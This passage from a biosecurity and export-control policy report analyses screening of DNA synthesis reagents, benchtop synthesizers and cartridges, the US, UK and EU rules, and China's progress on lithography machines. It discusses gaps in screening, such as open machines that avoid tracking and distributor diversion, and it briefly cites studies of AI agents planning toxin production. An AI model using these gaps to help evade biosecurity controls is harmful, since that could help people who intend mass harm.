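Phosphoramidites do better on need and substitution than the broth example suggests. Nearly all synthetic DNA starts from them, so they are needed for almost as many purposes as the DNA itself. They are also specialised chemicals that need careful manufacture, and the formula for full-length strands shows how much a loss of quality reduces the yield. On these two tests alone, a control on phosphoramidites might look about as good as one on DNA. But it loses information that a control on DNA would provide, and it burdens drug makers, which the guide's three reasons don't cover.

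Another account of the review does mention that burden. According to MATS's *Janika Schmitt*, a fellowship listing for a research project led by a Sentinel Bio programme officer, most candidates were too hard to monitor, too easy to replace or too burdensome for legitimate users relative to the security benefit. Six remained, and DNA synthesis reagents were not among them. Sentinel Bio is convinced that three deserve funding soon: repositories of live pathogens, contract research organisations, and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. It is still exploring cell-free expression systems (mixtures that make proteins without living cells), sellers of plasmids (small rings of DNA) and second-hand laboratory equipment.

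All three candidates that Sentinel Bio favours let the seller learn about the buyer's work. A repository knows which organism a customer has requested, and a contract laboratory has to know what experiment it is running. All three are close to the final use, and orders contain less detail at each step back towards raw materials.

Sentinel Bio funds DNA screening tools and has argued for mandatory screening, so it had a reason to hope that DNA would rank first. The ranking is also difficult to check because the field guide doesn't list or score the 200 alternatives. But the funder took on other points of control after the review, and the guide calls live pathogens comparably important. The argument about information doesn't depend on the ranking, because anyone can see what a reagent order contains.

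### What disappears when the check moves upstream

Chemical synthesis uses the same four phosphoramidites whatever the DNA sequence. A bottle bought to make the gene for a harmless fluorescent protein is identical to one bought to make a gene from a dangerous virus, and the buyer may not choose the sequence until months later. A government that moved its checks from DNA orders to reagent sales would therefore have to judge each sale by the customer alone.

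Invented figures illustrate how much harder it could be to screen reagent orders than DNA orders. Suppose that laboratories place a million DNA orders, ten of them from people who intend harm. A sequence check catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless order in 1,000, so staff have about 1,009 orders to examine, of which one in 112 is dangerous. If the orders are for reagents instead, a customer check catches five of the ten, because some malicious buyers look respectable, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless orders. Staff then have about 20,000 orders to examine, of which one in 4,000 is dangerous.

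Follow-up is also weaker for reagent orders. When a DNA order looks suspicious, the provider can ask why the customer wants that gene, and a real researcher can usually answer with a project, a grant or a biosafety approval. A reagent order gives the seller nothing specific to ask about. Nearly every buyer can truthfully answer, "We make DNA for our experiments," and a seller who doubted it would have to investigate the laboratory instead of the order.

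Counting quantities, which works for AI chips, can't make up for the lost information. Companies that sell older high-bandwidth memory to China may have to account for their stacks to within 1%, a margin far too wide for DNA reagents. Cassey gives about 10 kilograms as a common batch size for an oligonucleotide drug. A 1% discrepancy would be 100 grams, while a laboratory's DNA order usually weighs less than a thousandth of a gram. No realistic audit of a drug factory could be accurate enough to rule out a loss that would matter.

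When a laboratory makes its own DNA, no provider sees the sequence. Unless the synthesizer itself screens sequences, the only information available from outside the laboratory is who buys the reagents. This is the best argument for reagent checks, and both governments that have adopted them tied them to benchtop synthesizers.

### Customer checks in the American and British guidance

HHS asks makers of benchtop synthesizers to check anyone who buys their proprietary and sole-use reagents, including customers whom nobody checked when they acquired the machine. Because owners have to keep buying these reagents, the checks also cover machines that are already in laboratories or have changed hands, which a rule on new machines alone would miss.

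The guidance suggests several kinds of evidence that a customer is legitimate, including an employer, a research plan, grant numbers, publications, a business licence or the name of a biosafety officer. A manufacturer that still has doubts should refuse the sale, and HHS strongly encourages it to contact the FBI. The manufacturer should keep records for at least three years, and preferably for about eight.

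Makers should also track who uses their machines over time. HHS suggests a "closed loop," in which the machine works only with reagents from its maker, who verifies the customer at each purchase. Its two alternatives are to ask owners to report when they transfer a machine and to approve each new user account.

The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), repeats the check on proprietary reagents almost word for word but goes further by encouraging closed loops. It is also more specific about what a check should collect. Sellers should get the customer's name, address and stated purpose, plus at least one further item such as a publication record, a tax registration number or a biosafety officer's name. DNA providers should ask customers to update their details at least every 18 months.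 Sellers should report suspicious transactions to the Metropolitan Police.

These checks would cost very little compared with the machine, which costs $292,000. If a kit seller used human reviewers, at the field guide's $14.04 per customer, and repeated the check every 18 months, it would spend about $98 per customer on seven checks over ten years. A scientist using the machine would have some paperwork when opening an account and very little afterwards.

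Neither document is binding, but in 2024 the United States issued a framework that required recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that screen. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024), a compliance guide for machine makers, sets out six actions under that framework. The action on reporting suspicious orders covers synthetic DNA and benchtop machines but doesn't mention reagents. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and the new version had not appeared by June 2026.

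Neither government's document places duties on companies that sell only generic reagents such as standard phosphoramidites, although ordinary chemical synthesizers run on them. This gap follows from how generic and proprietary reagents are supplied. A maker of proprietary kits already knows every customer and has no rival who could supply the same machine, so a customer it refuses cannot buy the kits elsewhere. A phosphoramidite seller that refused a customer would often lose the order to another company.

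### Tracking reagents from factory to laboratory

The Institute for Progress's 2024 report on benchtop synthesizers proposed covering reagents more fully, with a standard customer check for both machines and reagents. All customers would go through basic identity and watch-list checks, and those who intend to make sequences of concern would get closer review. The criteria for a legitimate customer would be explicit, and a person would decide difficult cases. Vendors would receive preference in purchasing agreements if they screened and face penalties if they didn't.

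The report also called for a track-and-trace system modelled on the Drug Supply Chain Security Act, a 2013 American law that requires drug companies and distributors to record each change of ownership of prescription medicines. Every transfer of reagents would generate a record with the date, sender, recipient and a digital signature. Investigators who found a bottle in the wrong place could use the records to trace it to its last legitimate owner.

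In the formula, tracking reduces D, the amount of an input that arrives by diversion. It would make resale riskier and require distributors to identify customers they now barely know. But it would record only the bottle's movement. The drug system can rely on a pharmacist at the end of the chain who has a prescription for a named patient. Reagent tracking would end at a laboratory, with no record of what the laboratory made.

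Tracking would also be more useful for reagents that are harder to track. A proprietary kit usually goes straight from its maker to the user, so the maker's sales records already contain most of the information a tracking system would collect. Tracking would add much more for phosphoramidites, which may pass through distributors, but it would have to cover makers in the United States, Europe and China and all their customers. Most of the recorded volume would be for drug manufacture. If China, where a third of gene-length DNA providers have their headquarters, stayed outside the system, many of the providers that don't screen could keep buying untracked chemicals domestically.

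RAND returned to the subject in August 2026 with nine measures against biological attacks that use AI. One is to disrupt access to the materials an attacker would need, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). That is a much broader aim than tracking DNA synthesis reagents.

### Looking at several purchases together

Sellers might recover some of the lost information by looking at combinations of purchases. *Building Barricades* (2026), a study of how AI agents plan the biological production of toxins, recommends screening for distinctive groups of starting materials, reagents, equipment and protective clothing. It suggests comparing a customer's purchases with their past behaviour and with other customers' purchases, so that a sudden change would stand out even if the customer had legitimate access.

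Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one buyer in 100,000 intends harm, and that four kinds of purchase are each three times as common among malicious buyers as among ordinary ones. If the purchases were independent, a customer who made all four would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as likely to be malicious as the average customer, but the chance would still be only about one in 1,200. The real gain would be smaller, because a laboratory that buys one item for a common procedure tends to buy the others too.

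Sellers would also have to pool their records, since few customers buy everything from one company. DNA providers are only beginning to build a shared system for detecting dangerous sequences that a customer has split among several of them, even though they have the sequences to compare. Reagent sellers are more numerous, have less to compare and would be giving rivals a list of their customers. *Building Barricades* proposes this kind of screening for toxins, where an unusual starting material may itself be a warning, but every laboratory uses the same reagents for DNA synthesis, so ordering them is not a warning in itself.

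### Which reagents pass the tests

Reagents differ a good deal on the tests of need, substitution and cost to ordinary users:

| Reagent | Need | Substitutes and other suppliers | Cost to ordinary users | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard phosphoramidites | High: nearly all synthetic DNA starts from them | Few other methods, but many suppliers in several countries | High if governments restrict sales, lower for customer checks | Poor target for restriction; checks possible if the main producing countries agree |
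| Modified phosphoramidites for drugs | Low for making DNA, high for medicines | Not needed for ordinary DNA | Very high | No reason to control |
| Solid supports | High for standard synthesis | Several suppliers, shares unknown | High, since drug makers use them too | Too little evidence |
| Solvents and helper chemicals | High for standard synthesis | Very many suppliers | Very high | Fail |
| Proprietary kits for one firm's machine | High for that machine, low for DNA supply as a whole | None for the machine; ordering DNA by post for the user | Very low | Pass for customer checks |
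| Engineered enzymes used in-house | High for that company | The company never sells them | None | Nothing to check except the DNA |

Drug makers are the main reason for the poor cost ratings. They can't simply switch to another method if phosphoramidites become hard to buy. Many oligonucleotide drugs contain links that can take either of two mirror-image forms. Phosphoramidite chemistry produces a roughly random mixture of the two, while enzymes produce only one. A company that switched to enzymes would therefore be selling a different product from the one it tested in patients, and Cassey expects that repeating the trials would usually be too expensive and risky. Making drugs with enzymes would also require modified nucleotides that have no commercial supply chain yet.

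Drug makers would be easy to check, though not to restrict, because they are large companies that regulators already inspect and they order regularly. The expensive part of a phosphoramidite control would be checking the thousands of small laboratories, start-ups and universities that buy modest amounts. These checks might still be worthwhile if all the large suppliers adopted them together, because the cost per customer is low. The benefit would be modest, since the checks would catch people who can't present a plausible identity but miss those who work in a real laboratory.

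Enzymatic synthesis could change which inputs are worth controlling. The 2024 report from the Institute for Progress gives an error rate of about one in 70,000 letters for commercial enzymatic DNA, compared with about one in 7,500 for industrial-scale phosphoramidite synthesis. Both figures come from companies' own product pages and apply to DNA made in central plants with error correction. If enzymes replaced phosphoramidites for most uses, the essential inputs would be engineered enzymes and blocked letters, which few companies make today. Governments could then ask those companies to adopt customer checks before more suppliers entered the market.

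Phosphoramidites too had few suppliers until drug makers wanted more, which suggests that the opportunity to control enzymes would be short. The field is also still trying different approaches. *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (National Academies, 2026), the record of a series of expert workshops, mentions companies that use temperature to control synthesis. An early control on one kind of enzyme could push buyers towards another method, or persuade a large customer to pay for a second supplier.

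The wording of the current guidance would make this worse. HHS and DSIT both define proprietary reagents as those available only from the machine's maker. Once a second company sold a compatible kit, neither company's product would meet the definition, and the request to check customers would lapse for both just as customers gained a choice of sellers. Defining the reagents by their purpose, for example as any kit designed to run a benchtop synthesizer, would avoid the problem without covering the ordinary chemicals that drug makers use.

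## DNA synthesizers

A reagent order doesn't show what the buyer plans to make, but a DNA synthesizer can't start until someone enters a sequence, so a check built into the machine could screen that sequence. But the machine stays in the customer's laboratory for years, and its owner may lend it, resell it or take it abroad. Export rules cover only models that can produce long DNA, and few of those are in use so far.

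### Machines for short strands and machines for genes

The older type of machine, on sale since the 1980s, makes oligonucleotides, usually by adding phosphoramidites one at a time. In a 2024 report, the Institute for Progress named five makers (LGC, Biolytic, Kilobaser, Tsingke and Sierra Biosystems) and said they had no plans to greatly extend their machines' abilities.

The newer type is meant to produce gene-length DNA. Running the old process for longer doesn't work, because failures add up with every letter. Even with a 99% success rate per letter, only about three in ten million 1,500-letter strands would be complete. A machine for whole genes therefore has to join short pieces and deal with the faulty ones, which is difficult to do in one small device.

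The most recent list of machines is in Rossa's *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2026), written for a hackathon in April. Rossa compiled the list with the help of two AI systems, so the lengths in the table are best read as manufacturers' claims that still need checking.

| Machine and maker | Country | Product | Longest product, in letters | Reagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
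| MerMade (LGC) | Britain | Single strands | 200 | Several suppliers |
| Dr. Oligo (Biolytic) | United States | Single strands | 200 | Several suppliers |
| Kilobaser one (Kilobaser) | Austria | Single strands | 50 | Maker's cartridges |
| SYNTAX (DNA Script) | France | Single strands, made with enzymes | 120, or 165 with a special kit | Maker's cartridges |
| BioXp 3250 and 9600 (Telesis Bio) | United States | Double-stranded DNA, joined from short pieces made elsewhere | 7,000 and 1,800 | Maker's kits |
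| Evaleo (Evonetix) | Britain | Double-stranded DNA | "Gene-length"; on pre-order in April 2026 | Maker's chips and cartridges |
| Unnamed (Switchback Systems) | Unclear | Double-stranded DNA | "Gene-length"; in development | Probably maker's cartridges |

The Institute for Progress put the older machines' limit at under 80 letters, below the 200 in Rossa's list. Both figures could be right, since the limit depends on how many incomplete strands a buyer accepts. If each letter is added successfully 99% of the time, 45% of 80-letter strands are complete, compared with 14% of 200-letter strands.

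In 2024 the BioXp 9600 cost $418,700 and the SYNTAX cost $292,000, while Evonetix and Switchback had not announced prices. Rossa did not survey Asian makers systematically, so the table omits Tsingke, a Chinese company. Counting the makers in the table would therefore overstate how concentrated the market is, at least for short strands.

### The 1,500-letter export control

The Australia Group, the 43-member arrangement on chemical and biological exports, and the US Commerce Control List both cover synthesizers and assemblers that are partly or fully automated and designed for sequences longer than 1,500 letters. According to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, both lists also cover software that can design and build working genetic elements from sequence data. Exporters need a licence to send these goods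 outside the group, and sometimes within it. China and Russia are not members.

A gene of 1,500 letters codes for a protein of 500 amino acids, which is longer than most proteins, so the limit roughly separates machines that make whole genes from machines that make pieces of them. The limit also covers assemblers, so it applies to the BioXp, which starts from short pieces of DNA. In Rossa's list, the BioXp is the only machine above the limit that customers could already have installed.

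Export controls do not cover sales inside the exporting country. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the government has no authority to regulate the sale, use or transfer of most benchtop synthesis equipment. A laboratory in California can buy a BioXp and later sell it to another California laboratory without applying for permission.

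American re-export rules still apply when a controlled machine is resold from one country to another, but officials can enforce them only if they learn that it has moved, and the second owner may not know the rules exist. The Arms Control Association recommends requiring owners to report every sale or transfer to a government agency, but adds that checking compliance outside the United States would be difficult.

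Machines that make shorter strands fall below the export limit. That made sense when turning short strands into long DNA took rare skill, but the methods are improving. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a progress report from Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) conclude that screening gene-length DNA is no longer enough by itself, and they are supporting efforts to secure benchtop oligonucleotide machines too. A much lower limit would cover equipment that laboratories have used for forty years, and licensing officers would spend most of their time on universities and drug companies. Customer checks by the seller would suit these machines better.

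Some companies also sell the chemistry without a synthesizer. Telesis Bio, for example, offers a reagent kit that laboratories run on general-purpose liquid-handling robots. Rossa points out that the export control doesn't cover such kits because there is no dedicated machine to license. Controlling the robots would be as impractical as controlling the general-purpose generators in chipmaking tools, since nearly all of their buyers use them for something else. The kit's seller is therefore the only company well placed to check the customer.

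### Telesis Bio's distributors

Telesis Bio found in a voluntary internal review in late 2021 that distributors and resellers had sold "certain of our products" into embargoed countries, potentially violating American export control and sanctions law. The Institute for Progress quotes the company's statement disclosing this.

The Institute cites this as a violation of export controls on benchtop devices, but the statement is less specific. It lists the BioXp among the products the law restricts and Russia among the restricted destinations, but it doesn't say that a BioXp reached Russia or how many items distributors sold. The products involved may have been reagents.

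The case still shows how diversion could happen without a smuggler. Telesis sold to intermediaries, who resold to customers Telesis had not checked, and it learned of this only when it investigated. A synthesizer is about the size of a minifridge, so a distributor can ship one as ordinary freight. ASML knows where each of its 340 EUV machines is because its own engineers install and maintain them, but a laboratory equipment maker that sells through resellers may know only the reseller's address.

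### The forecasts of December 2024

The Institute for Progress worked with forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus to estimate when machines that make longer DNA strands would arrive and how many would sell. The figures below are from December 2024, and the ranges cover the middle half of the forecast.

| Question | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First benchtop machine for 5,000 letters | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
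| First benchtop machine for 10,000 letters | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| Price of the cheapest 5,000-letter machine in 2030 | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
| Machines sold worldwide that can make 1,000 letters | 92 | 17 to 297 |
| Machines sold worldwide that can make 5,000 letters | 54 | 11 to 172 |

The sales forecasts appear to be for 2030. All five questions must be about machines that build DNA from single letters, because Telesis Bio's machine could already join purchased pieces into longer DNA.

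One forecaster thought the technology mostly existed but demand was the larger uncertainty. Most laboratories can already buy pieces of up to 1,500 letters and join them without much trouble, so few would pay for a machine to do it. An ordinary gene costs $70 to $210 by mail, according to the Institute for Progress field guide of 2026, so a $190,000 machine costs as much as 900 to 2,700 genes before its owner buys reagents. The machine makes more sense for longer DNA. In 2024 the DNA company Elegen quoted $7,500 and 40 business days for a 12,000-letter piece, and 25 such orders would cost about as much as the machine. But customers who order that much long DNA, or who can't wait two months for it, are a small part of the market.

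Progress since then has been modest. By Rossa's figures, DNA Script's longest strand has grown from 120 letters to 165. By April 2026, Evonetix had started taking advance orders but was not yet selling its machine commercially, and Switchback was still developing its own. Molecular Assemblies discontinued its enzymatic synthesis product in November 2024, and its patents and know-how passed to a competitor two months later. The forecast of a 5,000-letter machine by September 2028 could still come true, since its range of dates begins only in August 2027.

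The question has become less informative. The forecasters judged a machine's capability by the length of the strands it makes, and the Institute wrote in 2024 that 120-letter strands were not immediately helpful for assembling a whole genome. But Monrad and colleagues report that methods for joining short strands are improving. If that continues, a machine could become a concern without its maker changing anything.

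### Acting while few machines are in use

The best argument for controlling synthesizers soon is that rules on new sales can't remove machines already installed. Chinese factories, for example, had hundreds of DUV machines before governments restricted them. The 2026 field guide calls the number of benchtop DNA machines small and says that building in access controls, usage records and sequence screening now would be "orders of magnitude easier" than retrofitting thousands of machines later. The Institute's 2024 report proposed requiring an independent security certificate before any benchtop machine goes on sale, much as American regulators require a safety submission for most medical devices.

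The Institute's forecasts make the deadline look less pressing. If customers buy 54 machines for 5,000-letter DNA by 2030 at $190,000 each, a government could buy them all back for about $10 million. At the upper end of both ranges, 172 machines at $298,000 each, it would pay about $51 million. A rule introduced in 2029 could still reach nearly all gene-length machines if someone knew where they were. Recording buyers and resales is therefore more urgent than settling every technical requirement.

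Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many benchtop instruments already in laboratories, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Her account seems to conflict with the field guide on how many there are, but she may be counting machines for short strands, which laboratories have been buying for decades, while the guide may be describing newer devices. No public count of either exists. For short strands, it is probably too late to act before the machines spread.

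Acting early also has drawbacks. Most makers of the newer machines are small companies that earn little or nothing from them, and they compete with mail-order providers that sometimes sell at a loss. They can offer speed and privacy, which matters because a drug company may not want anyone else to see its sequences. A rule that sends every sequence to an outside server takes away part of that privacy. Rules written for current designs may also fit later ones badly, as the kits for laboratory robots already show.

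These costs justify keeping early rules simple, but they are a weak reason to wait. A maker that hasn't finished its product can add a screening step with some engineering work, whereas one with machines in twenty countries has to persuade each owner to accept it. Sentinel Bio's staff wrote in June 2026, and again in November, that they knew of nobody working full-time on the security of benchtop machines.

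### Cartridges as a control after the sale

Suppose a laboratory buys a machine that runs only on its maker's cartridges, orders them every three months and keeps the machine for ten years. A rule on cartridge sales gives the maker forty chances to check the customer, compared with one under a rule on machine sales. If the laboratory sells the machine, then within a few months the maker either hears from a new customer or notices that orders have stopped.

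In the formula for output outside the regime, the need for cartridges makes a durable machine more like a consumable. If a machine can do 500 runs a year, or 5,000 over its life, and is diverted with 125 cartridges, the new owner gets only 125 runs, or 2.5% of its lifetime capacity, unless they find another source of cartridges. The same limit would apply to any machine that a distributor sold into an embargoed country, unless the distributor also sold cartridges there.

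A cartridge order for a synthesizer that builds DNA from single nucleotides shows who is buying and roughly how much DNA they make. An assembler such as the BioXp instead needs short pieces of DNA that match the intended sequence, so whoever makes those pieces to order can see what the customer is building and screen the sequence without any change to the machine.

Makers have a commercial reason to prefer cartridges, which bring in money long after the machine is sold. Rossa found that every easy-to-use machine above the 1,500-letter limit runs on its maker's own reagents, and proposes making this a legal condition for such machines. Rossa argues that makers would recover part of the cost by keeping sales that might otherwise go to cheaper refills. The finding covers only three companies, two of which had not yet delivered a product, so the pattern could easily change once the market grows.

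Heavy users have the most to gain from an open machine, one that accepts reagents from any supplier. If a maker's cartridges cost $300 more per run than generic reagents, a laboratory that does 400 runs a year pays an extra $120,000, and one that does 20 runs pays an extra $6,000. Buyers also have to consider that a small maker may fail, which would make a machine that depends on its cartridges useless. Molecular Assemblies' exit has probably added to this concern.

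If buyers move to open machines, the maker can't track them after the first sale. Their owners buy the same phosphoramidites and solvents as everyone else, and a reagent seller can't tell which machine a bottle is for. This may not matter much for the heavy users who would switch to save money, since they are mostly established companies that are easy to identify. But anyone who wants to avoid questions would also prefer open machines, however little DNA they make. Strict duties on cartridge sellers alone would push both groups toward open machines.

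Putting the sequence check in the machine avoids this, because the check works with any brand of reagent. The machine then needs some contact with a screening service, and laboratories that keep their equipment off the internet have objected. The Institute for Progress describes a compromise that the screening organisation SecureDNA has already built. A central server screens the sequence and issues a digital certificate, which staff carry to the machine on a small hardware token. The machine stays offline, but the sequence still goes to a server outside the laboratory.

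### What American and European rules ask of device sellers

The White House replaced its 2024 framework on DNA screening on 5 November 2026. Under the old framework, synthesizer makers selling to federally funded laboratories would have had to build sequence screening into their machines from 13 October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The new policy takes full effect a year later, in October 2027, but requires more.

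*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen every order of 50 letters or more with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening tool has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years for violations.

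The 50-letter threshold is far below the export control's 1,500, so the purchasing policy should reach machines such as the SYNTAX that exporters can ship without a biological-weapons licence. The policy also applies to domestic sales. It leaves out private laboratories and companies that take no federal money, and covers only new machines. The government encourages but doesn't require makers to offer trade-ins or buy back older machines, according to 王. NIST must carry out its share of the work with whatever money it has, and a later administration could withdraw the policy.

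Foreign makers that want American university customers will have to comply. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that American conditions on market access may spread screening abroad through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. In a small example from the field guide, a German DNA provider said it had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Device makers may respond more strongly, because universities are likely to be a larger share of their customers, but a maker that sells only to private companies has no such incentive.

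Congress could extend the rules to everyone. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). That summary doesn't mention companies that sell synthesizers. Rossa counts the bill as legislation on equipment but gets its title wrong, so the paper is weak evidence that the bill covers equipment.

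By mid-November neither the Senate bill nor a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law. NTI wants Congress to merge the two early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. It wants the combined bill to cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer that sells to American or foreign customers, whoever funds the buyer. Including resellers would address the kind of sale Telesis Bio discovered. Applying manufacturers' obligations to their exports would also cover short-strand machines, which the export control leaves out.

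The European Union's Biotech Act is at an earlier stage. The European Commission proposed it in December 2025, mainly to help biotechnology companies, and its security provisions include DNA screening. In June 2026 the main regulation still had to be translated into all EU languages before formal scrutiny, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* (2026). Member states agreed a position on an accompanying directive that month, but The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul, sparking new health safety debate* reports that the directive concerns genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing.

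Rossa expects the EU to set duties on equipment through delegated regulations, detailed rules that the Commission would write after the act has passed. If so, European device makers won't know their exact obligations for some time. DNA Script and Kilobaser are both based in the EU, and the export control doesn't apply to their machines because the machines make strands far shorter than 1,500 letters.

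## New suppliers of lithography machines and memory

A control on an input stops limiting output once makers outside the regime can supply enough of it. China is working towards that point in lithography and memory with state money, and in memory also with the profits of a worldwide boom. By late November 2026 it had a machine that produced extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light but had not made chips, a few immersion machines in trials, and a company that could make advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at a low yield.

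### From a laboratory result to an acceptable yield

A new supplier passes through four stages. It first gets a laboratory result showing that the physics works, such as a light source that emits EUV light. It then builds a working product, such as a lithography machine that prints a pattern used in a functioning chip, or a memory stack that passes a customer's tests. Next, it makes the product in volume, month after month, for paying customers. Finally, it reaches an acceptable yield, meaning that enough of the output works for customers to keep buying. A memory maker sees its yield in its own factory, but a lithography machine's faults lower the customer's yield, because the machine can spoil chips on every wafer it exposes.

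Chipmakers take a long time to adopt a working lithography machine in volume. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* estimates that a chipmaker needs about a year to compare a new machine with its ASML equipment and about another year to qualify it for a single layer of a chip. A machine that arrives for testing in 2026 would therefore add little to output before 2028. The stages can overlap, however, since a chipmaker with no other source may buy in volume while the yield is still poor.

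Most of the evidence consists of company announcements and anonymous accounts. According to CSIS, the announcements tend to overstate progress because Chinese firms, universities and local governments compete for Beijing's money and recognition, and good news helps them win it. In 2023 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's most established lithography company, announced an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, no chipmaker has deployed it, and state media deleted a report of its success shortly after publishing it.

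### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China's most important EUV machine was never announced. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor because the team failed to make it as small as ASML's machine and built a much larger one to get more power. By December 2025 it was producing EUV light but had made no working chips. In the summer of 2026, Tom's Hardware still knew of no wafer exposed on it.

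The account comes from two anonymous people who know the project. Outsiders cannot check it, but the usual reason to exaggerate is weak here because the project was secret and its engineers worked under false names.

Other reports concern only the light source. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while the sources in ASML's production machines deliver about 600, according to Tom's Hardware. Another group, led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, converts 3.42% of its laser energy into EUV light. A commercial machine needs about 5.5%, so Lin's design would need 1.6 times as much laser power to produce the same amount of light.

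A weaker light source makes a machine slower. Suppose a machine with a 600-watt source spends 10 seconds exposing each wafer and 10 seconds moving it, so it handles 180 wafers an hour. With a 100-watt source, the exposure takes 60 seconds and the machine handles 51 wafers an hour. ASML's own demonstration machines had sources of only about 10 watts in 2007, and its supplier Cymer reached about 40 watts in 2013, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Early machines in ASML's later NXE:3400 series had 125 to 150 watts, which was still too little for high-volume production.

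These comparisons are rough because companies measure the light in different places. ASML measures it after a mirror has collected and focused it. Langdao Silex, a start-up that Tsinghua University graduates founded in 2024, claimed more than 15 watts in the autumn of 2026, but it seems to have measured the light at the plasma, before any losses. It showed the source at a trade fair without switching it on, and expects to need another three to five years before it can sell it. EUVIC Optics, which raised about $7 million in November 2026, says its prototype is good enough for finding defects in chips and developing photoresist, according to ixbt.com's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Both jobs take much less light than printing chips in a factory.

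Beijing wants working chips from the Shenzhen machine by 2028, though Reuters' sources consider 2030 more realistic. Experts outside China are more doubtful. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* that China could manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a high-volume production machine within ten years. In October 2026, he suggested in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that China was publicising its newer prototypes partly to persuade the United States to lift its restrictions. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-backed projects have to show results. Both explanations fit the trade-fair announcements better than the Shenzhen project.

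Ahn's forecast is compatible with the 2030 target. The prototype would be a working product if it made a few working chips, whereas Ahn doubts that China will reach volume production. If the prototype made chips in 2030 and qualification took two years, production could begin in 2032 at the earliest, and only if more machines were ready by then.

### ASML's eighteen years as a yardstick

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV followed in 2019, after billions of euros of research. If China took equally long from its prototype of early 2025, it would have commercial chips in 2043. The UBS analyst Francois-Xavier Bouvignies wrote in 2026 that Chinese companies seemed to be where ASML was in 2004. ASML needed 15 more years from that point, and the same interval would give China commercial chips in 2041. His comparison is a looser guide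 to EUV because it appears to cover China's whole lithography industry.

China may develop EUV faster than ASML did, because ASML spent years finding out whether it could work in a factory and China already knows that it can. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the project is technically feasible and that only the timing is in question. China has also hired people who built ASML's machines, with signing bonuses that start at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The Chinese team salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them. A Chinese maker would also have customers who can't buy from ASML.

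Other differences could make China slower. ASML could buy each part from the world's best supplier, which for mirrors was Carl Zeiss. Reuters' sources say the Shenzhen machine lags mainly because researchers have struggled to get comparable optics. They also say the machine contains restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it knew of no such reports. Salvaged parts may be enough for one prototype, but producing a series of machines requires a factory for each part.

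An EUV production line also needs suitable masks, photoresists and pellicles (thin films that keep particles off the mask). Ahn expects that getting all of these to work together will take long experience. Secrecy may add to the delay, because Huawei, which coordinates the project, keeps its teams apart, and engineers whose parts must fit together may not know what the others are building.

A Chinese lithography machine could matter long before it matched ASML's. In the earlier example, one diverted ASML machine could support 1.5 million AI processors a year. A Chinese machine that exposed a fifth as many wafers an hour and ran for half as many hours would still support 150,000. That is not far below the 200,000 that Jeffrey Kessler told Congress was the most Huawei could make in 2025. ASML's present customers would refuse such a machine, but a chipmaker cut off by export controls might run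 it at a loss.

### Five immersion machines, then perhaps twenty

Chinese companies are further along with DUV immersion machines, the older type that makes all of China's advanced chips. In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company had begun producing them and planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. A day later Potkin, citing one anonymous source in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital from two state-owned shareholders. It has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier.

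ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Sterling in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. Five Chinese machines would be about 4% of that number, and twenty would be about 15%. Their share of output would be smaller if they are slower than ASML's. ASML's best immersion machine exposes 330 wafers an hour, and nobody has published a speed for Aishengna's. At half the speed, twenty Chinese machines would do the work of ten from ASML, or about 8% of a year's shipments.

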